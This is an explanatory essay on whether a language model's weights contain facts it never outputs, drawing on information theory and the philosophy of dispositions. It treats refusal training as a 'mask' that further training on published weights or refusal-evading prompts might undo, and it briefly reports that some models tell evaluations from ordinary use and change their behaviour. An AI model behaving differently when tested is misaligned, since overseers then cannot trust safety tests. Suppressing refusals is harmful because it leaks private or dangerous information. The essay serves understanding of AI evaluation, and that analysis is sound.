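# What It Means for Neural Network Weights to Contain Information They Do Not Output

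## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. The weights can contain information that rarely or never appears in the model's text. Researchers do not agree on what "contain" means here, or on when such information counts as knowledge.

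The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, in August 1991. Suppose a language model's training text included an article about the band that mentions this. If the model is given the article up to the point where the club's name should come, it may well continue with "Boardwalk". But if it is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it may name the wrong band or reply that it doesn't know. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures how often models store facts that they cannot recall.

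Is the fact in the weights of such a model? We could show that a book contains a fact by pointing to the sentence that states it, but nobody can do that with several hundred billion numbers, none of which is a word. If the fact is "in" the weights, it must be because of how the program uses those numbers when it runs, so we start with how the program runs.

### From training text to an answer on the screen

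A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the sequence is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and the rest to other tokens. The full set of probabilities is called the output distribution.

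A language model is a neural network, which is made of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, and passes on the result. The network's architecture, or plan, determines which multiplications happen and in what order. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

Training sets these values. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and computes an output distribution at each position. The training algorithm compares this distribution with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining covered more than 15 trillion tokens. When the network processes the sentence about Oasis, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that "Boardwalk" becomes slightly more likely after those words, but it keeps no separate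 copy of the sentence. Later sentences on other subjects change many of the same weights, so information about the gig remains in the network only if those changes don't erase it.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. They use instructions paired with example responses to imitate. They also use pairs of responses in which a person or another model has preferred one to the other, and the algorithm makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. For mathematics and similar subjects, where a program can check the result, they reward correct answers. All of these methods change the weights, so fine-tuning can add a fact or change how readily the model outputs a fact it already contained. The two effects can look the same to someone who sees only the outputs.

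After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. When a user types a prompt, such as a question about the Boardwalk, the software puts the developer's standing instructions in front of it, cuts the combined text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, perhaps a thousand long. Each layer of the network in turn uses its weights to transform these lists into new ones, called hidden states. The network computes the output distribution from the last hidden states, which completes one forward pass.

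The software then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. The user sees the chosen tokens but not the hidden states, and usually not the probabilities of the tokens that weren't chosen.

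The weights stay the same for every prompt, while the network computes new hidden states from the weights and the prompt's tokens. Prompting changes only the hidden states, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a model loses whatever it picked up during a conversation when the conversation ends. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of a model whose training ended before the 2026 men's football World Cup final. Argentina held the title from 2022 until that final, and the model will keep naming them as champions. A user can paste the new result into the prompt and get a correct answer, but that answer comes from the prompt, and the weights remain out of date.

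If a question lists Oasis as one of four bands to choose from, the prompt already contains the correct name, and a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. A correct choice is still evidence about the weights, but weaker than a correct answer to an open question.

Weights don't store information as readable text, so every claim about what they contain depends on a readout procedure, meaning any method of getting information out of a model. Prompting the model is one such procedure, and sampling the same prompt a thousand times is another. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's hidden states, such as whether an answer is correct. Fine-tuning can also serve as a readout procedure if one trains the model a little further and looks at what it then produces. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with the hardware can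 inspect the hidden states or continue the training. Others keep their weights private, and outsiders mostly have to rely on prompts and replies.

### Bits and code length

The output distribution also gives a way of measuring information. Suppose the first gig could have taken place at any of eight clubs, all equally likely. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to settle which, because each answer halves the field, from eight to four to two to one. An event of probability 1/8 therefore costs 3 bits. In general, if a model gives something the probability p, then

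code length = −log₂ p

so that a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits and a certainty costs nothing. The name comes from the design of codes. An efficient code spends short strings on likely messages and long strings on unlikely ones, and this formula gives the ideal length.

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their code lengths in bits add. Suppose a model splits the club's name into "Board" and "walk". If it gives "Board" a probability of 1/8, and "walk" a probability of 1/2 after "Board", the whole name has a probability of 1/16 and a code length of 3 + 1 = 4 bits.

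Code length also determines how often a name turns up in samples. A name with a code length of 4 bits appears about once in 16 samples, and one with a code length of 20 bits about once in a million. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens needs 16 bits per token, or 48 bits for a three-token name. If a trained model needs only 20 bits for the same name, that is a reduction of 28 bits, yet hardly anyone who chats with the model will see the name. Much of the reduction may have nothing to do with the fact about the gig, because a model that has learned English spelling and how clubs are usually named will already need far fewer than 48 bits. But some of it may well come from information about the gig, and this is the simplest way in which weights can carry information that almost never appears in the output.

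### Three claims in the word "contains"

Someone who maintains that a model's weights contain the fact about Oasis could mean any of three things.

The least demanding claim is that the weights carry information about the fact. Someone with the weights, and unlimited time and skill to study them, could then make a better prediction of where Oasis first played than someone without the weights. This may still be impossible in practice. Similarly, if everyone has forgotten the password to an encrypted file, endless guessing might recover the text, but for practical purposes the text is gone.

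A different claim is that some procedure can extract the fact. This claim is incomplete without a named procedure, since prompting the model with the opening of the article may produce the club's name while a question in the reverse direction produces nothing useful. A procedure can also add information of its own. If someone fine-tunes a model on a history of Manchester nightclubs and the model then outputs the name Oasis, the fact may have come from the history.

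Most people would want more than one successful completion before saying that a model knows a fact. A singer, after all, can pronounce a line of Italian correctly without knowing what it means. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model answers correctly in different wordings and in both directions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) study "hidden knowledge" that output probabilities fail to reveal. They judge knowledge by whether right answers rank above wrong ones, and they note that the field has no well-defined notion of it. Jurafsky and Martin advise readers to treat words like "knowledge" as convenient shorthand when they are applied to models. That is sensible advice for a textbook, but it leaves open what the words mean in that context.

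If a model reliably answers questions about Oasis without outside help, its weights must contain the information. But weights can also contain a fact that the model doesn't reliably answer questions about, either because no known procedure extracts it or because the model produces it only in one fixed wording.

### Four reasons for silence

When a model fails to name Oasis, its weights may not contain the fact. The training text may never have mentioned the gig, or may have mentioned it so rarely that later training erased what the model had learned of it. Or the weights may contain the fact but the model fails to recall it, as with the model that can finish the article's sentence but cannot answer the question about the club.

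Training may also have suppressed the answer, as it might with a private person's social security number. Instruction-training data can include requests for such information, each followed by a refusal, and training on preferred and rejected responses lowers the probability of replies that the raters disliked. The model learns to refuse, but the number may still be in the weights if it was there before this training.

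The model may also withhold the answer, meaning that the information affects what it does but is left out of what it reports. For example, a model acting as quizmaster might give hints that all point to Oasis, yet tell a player who asks that it has no particular band in mind. There is no sharp line between suppression and withholding, since training can produce both. A rough test is whether the information still affects the model's other behaviour. A refusal that is the same in every setting looks like suppression. Withholding is more likely if the model's silence depends on who is asking and it uses the answer in other ways.

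All of these can look alike in the model's output. Badly worded questions add to the confusion, because a model might give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong. For example, "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" could be asking for the first band ever to appear there or for a band that made its debut there, and Oasis was not the only band to do so.

How to make a model more accurate depends on why it gets facts wrong. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or broader training data when the facts are missing from the model. When the model has stored the facts but fails to recall them, they look to later training that helps it use what it has stored. Someone who buys a larger model to fix a recall problem may be spending money on the wrong solution.

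A model may contain private information even if it does not output it. Web text contains phone numbers and email addresses, and Jurafsky and Martin note that attempts to filter them out do not always succeed. No prompt can recover a phone number that never entered the weights, but if the model has just learned to refuse to give the number, the protection lasts only until somebody finds a readout procedure that gets around the refusal. Much of the text that developers train on is also under copyright, and it is still disputed whether American fair-use law permits this. Whether the weights contain a copy of a book is a separate question, and the answer may depend on how much prompting it takes to extract a passage and how much of the passage the prompt supplied.

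These distinctions may matter most in safety testing. If a developer asks a new model for instructions for making a weapon and gets none, the model may be unable to provide them, or the information may be suppressed. If the weights are public, anyone can try to undo suppression with further training. Gekhman and colleagues warn that undisclosed knowledge may also surface unexpectedly, in outputs that nobody meant to share. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press notice for a report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model's failure to give instructions during a test is poor evidence of what it will do after release.

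## When one object contains information about another

The weakest claim about the Oasis fact was that someone who has the weights can predict it better than someone who doesn't. Two mathematical theories make that claim precise by measuring information in bits. Claude Shannon published one in 1948, and Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the other in the 1960s. Neither theory limits how long someone may spend computing the prediction. Later work adds such limits, which can completely change how much information one object is found to contain about another.

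### Shannon's measure needs a distribution

Shannon's basic quantity is entropy, the average code length of an outcome under the best possible code:

H(X) = sum over all x of p(x) · log₂ 1/p(x)

For eight equally likely clubs this comes to 3 bits. Suppose a friend who knows where Oasis first played tells you only which side of the river the club is on, and there are four clubs on each side. You now need 2 bits to settle the matter instead of 3, so the friend's remark was worth 1 bit. Mutual information is the same subtraction in general form:

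I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average entropy that Y still has for someone who has seen X.

Every term is an average over a probability distribution. That suits an engineer designing a telephone line, who has to cope with any message a customer might send, but not someone who has downloaded one file of weights. If we treat the club where Oasis played its first gig and the values of the trained weights as settled, each has probability 1 and an entropy of zero, so their mutual information is zero however well the model answers questions. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex the messages are. They also quote Kolmogorov's remark that the probabilistic definition works for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it isn't clear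 how to apply it to a novel.

An experimenter can supply the missing distribution by drawing training texts at random and training a new model on each draw. This is one way to measure memorization in bits. The result is an average over many models, so it describes the training method. It also assumes an ideal reader. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) explain in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that Shannon's quantity is an upper limit, which a reader can reach only by knowing the true distribution.

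### Kolmogorov's measure and the length of the readout

Kolmogorov complexity applies to single objects. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The shortest program for a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than one that quotes them in full, because there are too few short programs to cover most strings. Fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c of all n-bit strings can have a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself. For c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

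The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That hardly matters for a megabyte of text, but the translator may be longer than the description of a single club's name. The definition therefore works better for long passages, or for thousands of facts together, than for one fact.

The conditional form K(x | w) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can also read w. Kolmogorov defined the information in w about x as the difference, as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) sets out:

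I(w : x) = K(x) − K(x | w)

The algorithmic information that the weights w contain about a text x is the number of bits that w saves us in describing x. We can apply this measure to one set of weights and one text without imagining any others. Grünwald and Vitányi show that when there is a distribution, the average of this quantity is close to Shannon's mutual information.

The definition counts the length of the readout procedure because otherwise any weights would contain every text. For any text x, there is a program that stores x in its own code, ignores the weights w and prints x. If a successful readout were enough, that program would prove that the weights of a chess engine contain *Hamlet*. But a program that ignores w can't be shorter than K(x), so it leaves a difference of zero, and the definition does not count x as information in the weights.

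The same accounting applies to the readouts people use in practice. If someone fine-tunes a model on a history of Manchester nightclubs, the history is part of the procedure. If a prompt quotes half of a passage, only the other half can count as evidence about the weights. Repeated sampling also adds information, though less obviously. Someone who picks a 20-bit name out of a million samples has to specify which sample it is, and that takes about 20 bits. The weights still account for the reduction from 48 bits to 20, but the person choosing supplied the rest. Description-length probing applies this kind of accounting to classifiers trained on a model's hidden states.

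Nobody can compute K(x) in general (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*). The length of a program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but there might always be a shorter program. For a language model, the K(x | w) term in the subtraction is fairly easy to bound, because a passage's code length under the model is an approximate upper bound on it. To conclude that the weights contain the passage, we also need to know that K(x) is high, which nobody can prove for ordinary English. We can be nearly certain that K(x) is high for a string generated by coin tosses, so random strings are unusually good test material.

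### An encrypted file

Suppose someone tosses a coin 8 million times, saves the results as a 1 MB file and encrypts it with a standard cipher and a random 256-bit key. The resulting ciphertext is about as long as the file and looks just as random. How much information about the file does the ciphertext contain?

The file has a complexity of about 8 million bits. Given the ciphertext, a program can produce the file using only a decryption routine and the key. If the routine takes 10,000 bits and the key takes 256, K(file | ciphertext) is at most 10,256 bits. The ciphertext therefore contains at least about 7.99 million of the file's 8 million bits, or 99.87%, though a person without the key can't guess any of them noticeably better than chance.

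If the original file was random, even unlimited computing time would not be enough to recover it from the ciphertext alone. Someone could decrypt the ciphertext with every possible key, but this would produce 2^256 files that all look like coin tosses, with no way to tell which was the original. The ciphertext lacks the 256 bits of information needed to identify it. If the file had been a novel, only one key would have produced readable English, and a short program could have tried every key until it found that one. The ciphertext would then have contained practically the whole novel, and computing time would have been the only obstacle to recovering it.

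The result also depends on the key being much shorter than the file. If the key is random and as long as the file, at 8 million bits, the ciphertext could decrypt to any file of that length. K(file | ciphertext) is then about 8 million bits, so the ciphertext contains no information about the file, even though it looks the same as the short-key ciphertext to anyone without the keys.

### Length, running time and search

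Readout procedures differ in length, running time, and how hard they are to find. In the encryption case, the procedure is short and runs in a moment on a laptop, so the only difficulty is finding the key.

The theorems that follow from a set of axioms are hard to read out for another reason, which is that finding them takes too long. A competent programmer could write a short program that goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks which of them are valid proofs and prints what they prove. In Kolmogorov's sense, then, the axioms contain all their theorems up to any given length of proof, apart from the few bits needed to state that length. The program needs no secret key, but it is far too slow to use. With an alphabet of 64 symbols there are 2^600 strings of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are longer than that.

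K charges only for length. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, uses a measure that charges for running time as well. In the usual modern notation, which *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives, it is

Kt(x | w) = the minimum of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time)

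over all programs p that print x from w. Doubling the running time costs one bit. There is a good reason for that exchange rate. Someone who had no idea which program to use would have to try them all. There are 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, and running each of them for t steps takes 2^ℓ · t steps, or 2^(ℓ + log₂ t). So Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time that a blind search would take, as *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, points out.

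Levin showed that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is, up to a constant factor, the fastest way to solve any problem whose answers we can check quickly. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives this factor as 2 to the power of the best program's length in bits. If that program is 300 bits long, the search can take about 10^90 times as long as running the program.

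If decryption takes a billion steps, or about 2^30, then Kt(file | ciphertext) is at most about 10,286 bits. That is tiny next to 8 million bits, so the ciphertext still contains nearly all of the file even when we count running time. But a search that takes 2^10,286 steps is hopeless. Even a codebreaker who already had the decryption routine and lacked only the key would face up to 2^286 steps. For the encrypted novel, we could leave the key out of the program and have the program try every key. The program would be 256 bits shorter and take up to 2^256 times as long, so Kt would stay about the same.

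Similarly, if running time were ignored, a proof would contain almost no information beyond the statement it proves, because a short program could find it by searching. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) therefore uses Kt, which takes running time into account, to measure the information in a proof, given the statement.

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, recommends a measure he calls logical depth, which is roughly the time an object's most concise descriptions take to run, as distinct from their length. His later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record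 of coin tosses is shallow too, because a program can quickly print a copy of it and no description is much shorter. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because they look random but a short, slow program produces them, although nobody has proved that no short program is faster.

The essay also applies depth to pairs of objects. One object is deep relative to another if all the near-shortest programs that compute it from the other are slow. Theorems with long proofs are probably deep relative to their axioms. Bennett separately calls an object "cryptic" if its near-shortest descriptions are hard to find from the object itself, and he suggests that the plaintexts of a good cipher are cryptic relative to their ciphertexts.

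The difficulty of search rests on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers rely on these functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm for computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity fails on a non-negligible share of inputs. This complexity is the length of the shortest description that generates a string within a time limit. An efficient algorithm may be unable to recognise that a string has a short, fast description. Goldberg and colleagues add that recognising that one exists doesn't automatically give us the description.

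With unlimited computing time, a string w contains about as much information about a string x as x does about w. For example, two large primes and their product can each be computed from the other. But multiplying is quick, and factoring seems to be very slow. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites the general result that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

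### Usable information

In Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories, processing an object can't increase the information it holds about something else, apart from small terms for the processing program. Levin wrote, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". Yet decryption is processing, and it helps the reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that accounts for this benefit by specifying the readers in advance.

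They start with a family V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f takes an observation X, or an empty input ∅, and returns probabilities for Y. The difficulty of predicting Y is the lowest average code length that any member of the family achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that X makes possible:

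I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must allow predictions that ignore X, so that observing X never makes the best prediction worse. If V includes every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose an army intercepts enemy messages, half of which order an attack. The best prediction of whether a message orders an attack, made without reading it, has an average log loss of 1 bit. If the messages are in plain language, a decent classifier might give the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time, which reduces the loss to 0.15 bits, so the plain text has 0.85 bits of usable information. If the messages are in code, the classifier can only guess, so the loss stays at 1 bit and the usable information is zero. Decryption therefore increases the usable information, although Shannon's measure is the same for both versions if the cipher can be broken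 in principle.

The 1 MB file is a harder test. V-information needs a distribution, so suppose someone encrypts thousands of random 1 MB files with the same key. If no member of the family V can decrypt them, the ciphertexts contain no usable information about the files. If one member has the key built in, they contain about 8 million bits per file. The result is also about 8 million bits if V is all programs that run in under a minute, which seems a fair description of a realistic reader. One of those programs has the key written into it, and the formula uses the best member of the family, whether or not anyone could find it. The usable information falls to almost nothing only if every file has its own key, because no single program can then hold all the keys.

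Xu and colleagues get a value near zero for their own encryption example because they take V to be a class of language-processing functions, which excludes decryption. The result depends on that choice, though it is a reasonable one. V-information restricts which predictors can be used, but it does not account for their length or the search needed to find them.

Pimentel and Cotterell instead limit the reader's data, measuring how much information a reader who follows Bayes' rule could extract after seeing a given number of examples. As the number of examples grows, this quantity approaches V-information. But their reader has unlimited computing power. Given one file and its ciphertext, a Bayesian reader who initially considered every key possible could immediately rule out all the wrong ones, which no real codebreaker can do.

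In practice, researchers estimate V-information by training models. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, fine-tune one model to predict Y from X and another to predict Y without X, and compare their code lengths on new examples. They acknowledge that training may not find the best member of a large family. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the training failed. In the encryption case, training would almost certainly miss the key, and the estimate would be close to zero even if the true value for the family was 8 million bits.

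### Epiplexity

V-information compares how well a reader predicts with and without X. It doesn't tell us how much the reader needs to have learned in order to predict that well. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure this too. They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to some data X, and draw samples from them, within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program that minimizes

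length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of this best program is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T(X). The other term is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the part that remains unpredictable. A longer program is better only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can give every outcome the same probability. The endless repetition of 01 has little of either. A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that provably resembles coin tosses on both measures. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is low, because the seed and the generator describe it. But an observer with limited time and no seed finds nearly maximal entropy and hardly any structure to learn.

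They also trained language models on three simple rules for updating a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depended only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, and the models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted as well as they ever would, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly and absorbed a lot of structure. All three rules are about equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them.

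Finzi and colleagues use the game-playing program AlphaZero as another example. It learned superhuman chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm are short, so the weights add very little information by Kolmogorov's measure. But producing them took thousands of hours on specialized chips, and they hold megabytes of useful structure for anyone who can't repeat the computation.

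Epiplexity is hard to measure, and the paper's simpler method estimates it from the training record. If encoding a token took 10 bits when the model first trained on it and takes 4 bits with the finished model, that token adds 6 bits to the estimate. The total over all tokens is the estimated information in the weights. This is only a heuristic, partly because it relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under time limits. A more rigorous method trains a second model on text generated by the first, and takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times higher, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the amounts.

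The definition of epiplexity counts a program's length and limits its running time, but it uses the best program within that limit, even if nobody could find it. If we apply the conditional version to thousands of files encrypted with one key, the best program includes the key, because adding about 10,000 bits to the program shortens the encoding of every file by 8 million bits. Practical estimates would not reflect the key, because training would not find it. These estimates come from trained networks, and the training time counts toward the limit.

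More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power had to learn a growing number of patterns and how they collide. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the updates one by one did better. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply, because a program that applies the rule is short.

### What "contains" means for a particular observer

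We can now say that weights contain information about x, for a given observer, to the extent that having the weights shortens the best description of x that the observer could find and run. This definition keeps Kolmogorov's subtraction but restricts which programs count. Finzi and colleagues' definitions formalize part of this, since they allow the program to read a fixed string, such as a trained model. The requirement that the observer could find the program is harder to formalize, and none of the definitions above fully captures it.

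Under this definition, the same object can contain a lot of information for one observer and none for another, and the more powerful observer doesn't always get more. The encrypted novel contains the whole text for someone with unlimited time and nothing for the rest of us. AlphaZero's weights contain a lot of information about chess for us, but almost none for someone with unlimited time, who could work it all out from the rules.

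The claim "The weights contain the name of the club" may be false for a user who can only ask questions and true for a researcher who can read the hidden states. The user and the researcher don't disagree about the model if each specifies which prompts, tools and prior knowledge the claim allows.

A successful readout is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a readout produces more information than its own length can account for, the weights contain that information for anyone who can use the readout and didn't already have the answer. If every readout fails, we learn only that the procedures people tried didn't work. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the relevant observer is anyone with enough hardware, using any method discovered later, and no test can cover all of those methods in advance.

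## Dispositions that are present but do not show

A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. A wine glass that stands in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. Many claims about language models also describe dispositions. For example, the claim that a model can name the club where Oasis first played means that it would output the name if asked, and this may be true even if nobody has asked.

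The harder cases are those in which someone asks for the information and the model does not output it. The model may not contain the information, or something may be preventing it from producing the answer. Philosophers have discussed the same problem using examples such as glasses, wires and poisons, and they disagree about what it takes for something to have a disposition when the expected response does not occur.

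### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

The obvious account turns a disposition into a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states it like this:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, which says that an object is disposed to give response M under condition C if and only if it would give M if C occurred. The analysis implies that a fragile glass would break if struck, and that anything that would break if struck is fragile. Both claims seem to have exceptions.

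C. B. Martin's counterexample uses an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple analysis counts it as live, although it is dead until that moment. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead on contact. A fink is something that adds or removes a disposition at the moment of testing. Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that an ordinary circuit breaker does the reversed device's job if it cuts the current before enough has flowed to electrocute anyone.

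Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird give the example of a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing is a mask, which, unlike a fink, leaves the disposition intact and blocks the process by which a blow would normally break the glass.

The last case is the Hater of Styrofoam, which Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater can't bear this sound, and whenever he hears it he comes and tears the dish apart. A dish within his earshot would end up broken if struck, but it is no more fragile than any other styrofoam dish. The Hater is a mimicker, something that produces the response typical of a disposition in a thing that lacks the disposition.

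### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis thought the conditional could be saved. Suppose a sorcerer is fond of a glass and has resolved to cast a spell on it if anything strikes it, changing its structure before it can break. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are plainly fragile. Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The sorcerer's glass must therefore be fragile too, even though it would survive a blow.

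What makes it fragile is some property B, presumably its molecular structure, which would join with the blow to cause the breaking. The spell works by removing B. Lewis therefore asks what would happen if B stayed. Slightly simplified, his analysis is:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M

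Holding everything about the glass fixed would be a mistake, because a glass that stayed exactly as it was during a blow couldn't bend or vibrate, so it would never break. The full version also requires B to include all of the glass's own properties that help cause the break. Otherwise, a glass with only half the properties it needs to break would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

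This analysis handles finks but not masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout and still doesn't break. Mimickers are also a problem. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that makes the sound, and that structure helps cause its destruction, so the analysis seems to imply that the dish is disposed to break.

Lewis replied that these cases only show that we have described the dispositions carelessly. On his view, a poison is something that kills if swallowed without its antidote, and a fragile thing is one that breaks through a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't involve the Hater. He admitted that not every dispositional concept requires such a process, since we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by leaving its victims open to other infections.

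The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a tension in this reply. If a glass in packing isn't disposed to break when struck, but an identical glass outside it is, then dispositions depend on the surroundings. Yet Lewis's argument against the simple analysis relied on dispositions being intrinsic. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser tries to avoid the tension by changing the conditional. The revised test is whether the glass would break if B, the blow and the breaking were linked only through the direct interaction of B and the blow. This excludes a sorcerer who steps in to prevent the breaking and a Hater who steps in to cause it. It is less clear what the test excludes when the thing that steps in is part of the object.

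### More specific dispositions, or dispositions that come in degrees

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They argue that it is instead disposed to break when struck in the absence of packing, which fits the analysis because the glass would break if someone struck it without the packing. They treat finks and mimickers the same way. On their view, a styrofoam dish with the Hater nearby is disposed to break when struck, but not disposed to break when struck in his absence.

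One objection to this defence is that it makes a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings. Turyn raises another objection to such specific descriptions in *On dispositional masks*. Infinitely many things could mask the glass's fragility, so a complete list of exclusions would never end, and ordinary speakers don't have such a list in mind when they call a glass fragile. If the laws of nature involve chance, the glass may have some probability of surviving even the most precisely described blow.

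David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion. They consider all the possible scenarios in which C happens, each specified in every detail that could affect the outcome, such as the height of a glass's fall and the hardness of the floor. The thing is disposed to M in C if it would M in enough of these scenarios, and what counts as enough depends partly on the context. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile because it would break in enough of the possible falls, most of which involve no bubble wrap. Their account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a yes-or-no conditional can't. However, the proportion is hard to define, because there are infinitely many possible falls, some surely matter more than others, and nobody has a clear rule for counting or weighting them.

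Masks also come in degrees. Turyn counts bubble wrap as a mask if it lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 10% to 1%, even when the glass breaks anyway. If we had to wait for the outcome to decide whether the wrap was a mask, we couldn't use the concept to predict anything.

### Refusals, fine-tuning and helpful prompts

These cases were not designed with language models in mind, so applying them to these models requires an argument. Asking the model a question corresponds to striking the glass, a correct answer corresponds to the glass breaking, and the weights correspond to the glass's molecular structure.

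A model's refusal to give out someone's phone number does not show whether the number is still in its weights. Suppose the model learned the number in pretraining and was later trained to decline requests for it. If the number is still there, the refusal is a mask. It blocks the answer without removing the information, as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. If the later training erased the number, a closer comparison is annealing, the heat treatment that glass-blowers use to make a new joint less fragile. Calling the refusal a mask therefore assumes that the number remains, which a tester still has to show.

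Fine-tuning during a test resembles a fink. Training on the nightclub history, for example, may create the disposition that the tester wanted to detect, as Martin's device does with the dead wire. Fine-tuning on other subjects may do the reverse and overwrite the fact. A prompt can't be a fink because it doesn't change the weights. Lewis's requirement that B stay in place is therefore met whenever testers use only prompts, and his analysis then adds very little to the simple one. It is most useful for readout procedures that change the weights.

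A prompt that supplies the answer resembles a mimicker. If a user writes that Oasis made their debut at the Boardwalk and then asks where Oasis made their debut, almost any model will output the right name. The response is correct but produced in the wrong way, like the breaking of the styrofoam dish. Lewis's demand for a direct and standard process fits this case well, provided the standard process is one that gets the name from the weights. Hints and multiple-choice options are milder versions of this problem. A tester can check for them by giving the same prompt to a model whose training text never mentioned the gig. If that model does equally well, the correct answer is due to the prompt.

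Manley and Wasserman's account may suit models better than glasses. A model has a maximum prompt length and a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and for each one the output distribution gives the probability of any answer. This removes the problem of infinite sets, but the weighting problem remains. A model might reveal the phone number in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, but in one of every 20 requests from people who have studied how to get round its refusals. Whether it is disposed to reveal the number depends on which requests we count and how many leaks we will tolerate.

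### When the mask is inside the object

The packing that masks a glass's fragility is outside the glass, whereas refusal training changes the model's own weights, so if it masks a disposition, the mask is intrinsic to the model. Philosophers disagree about whether intrinsic masks are possible.

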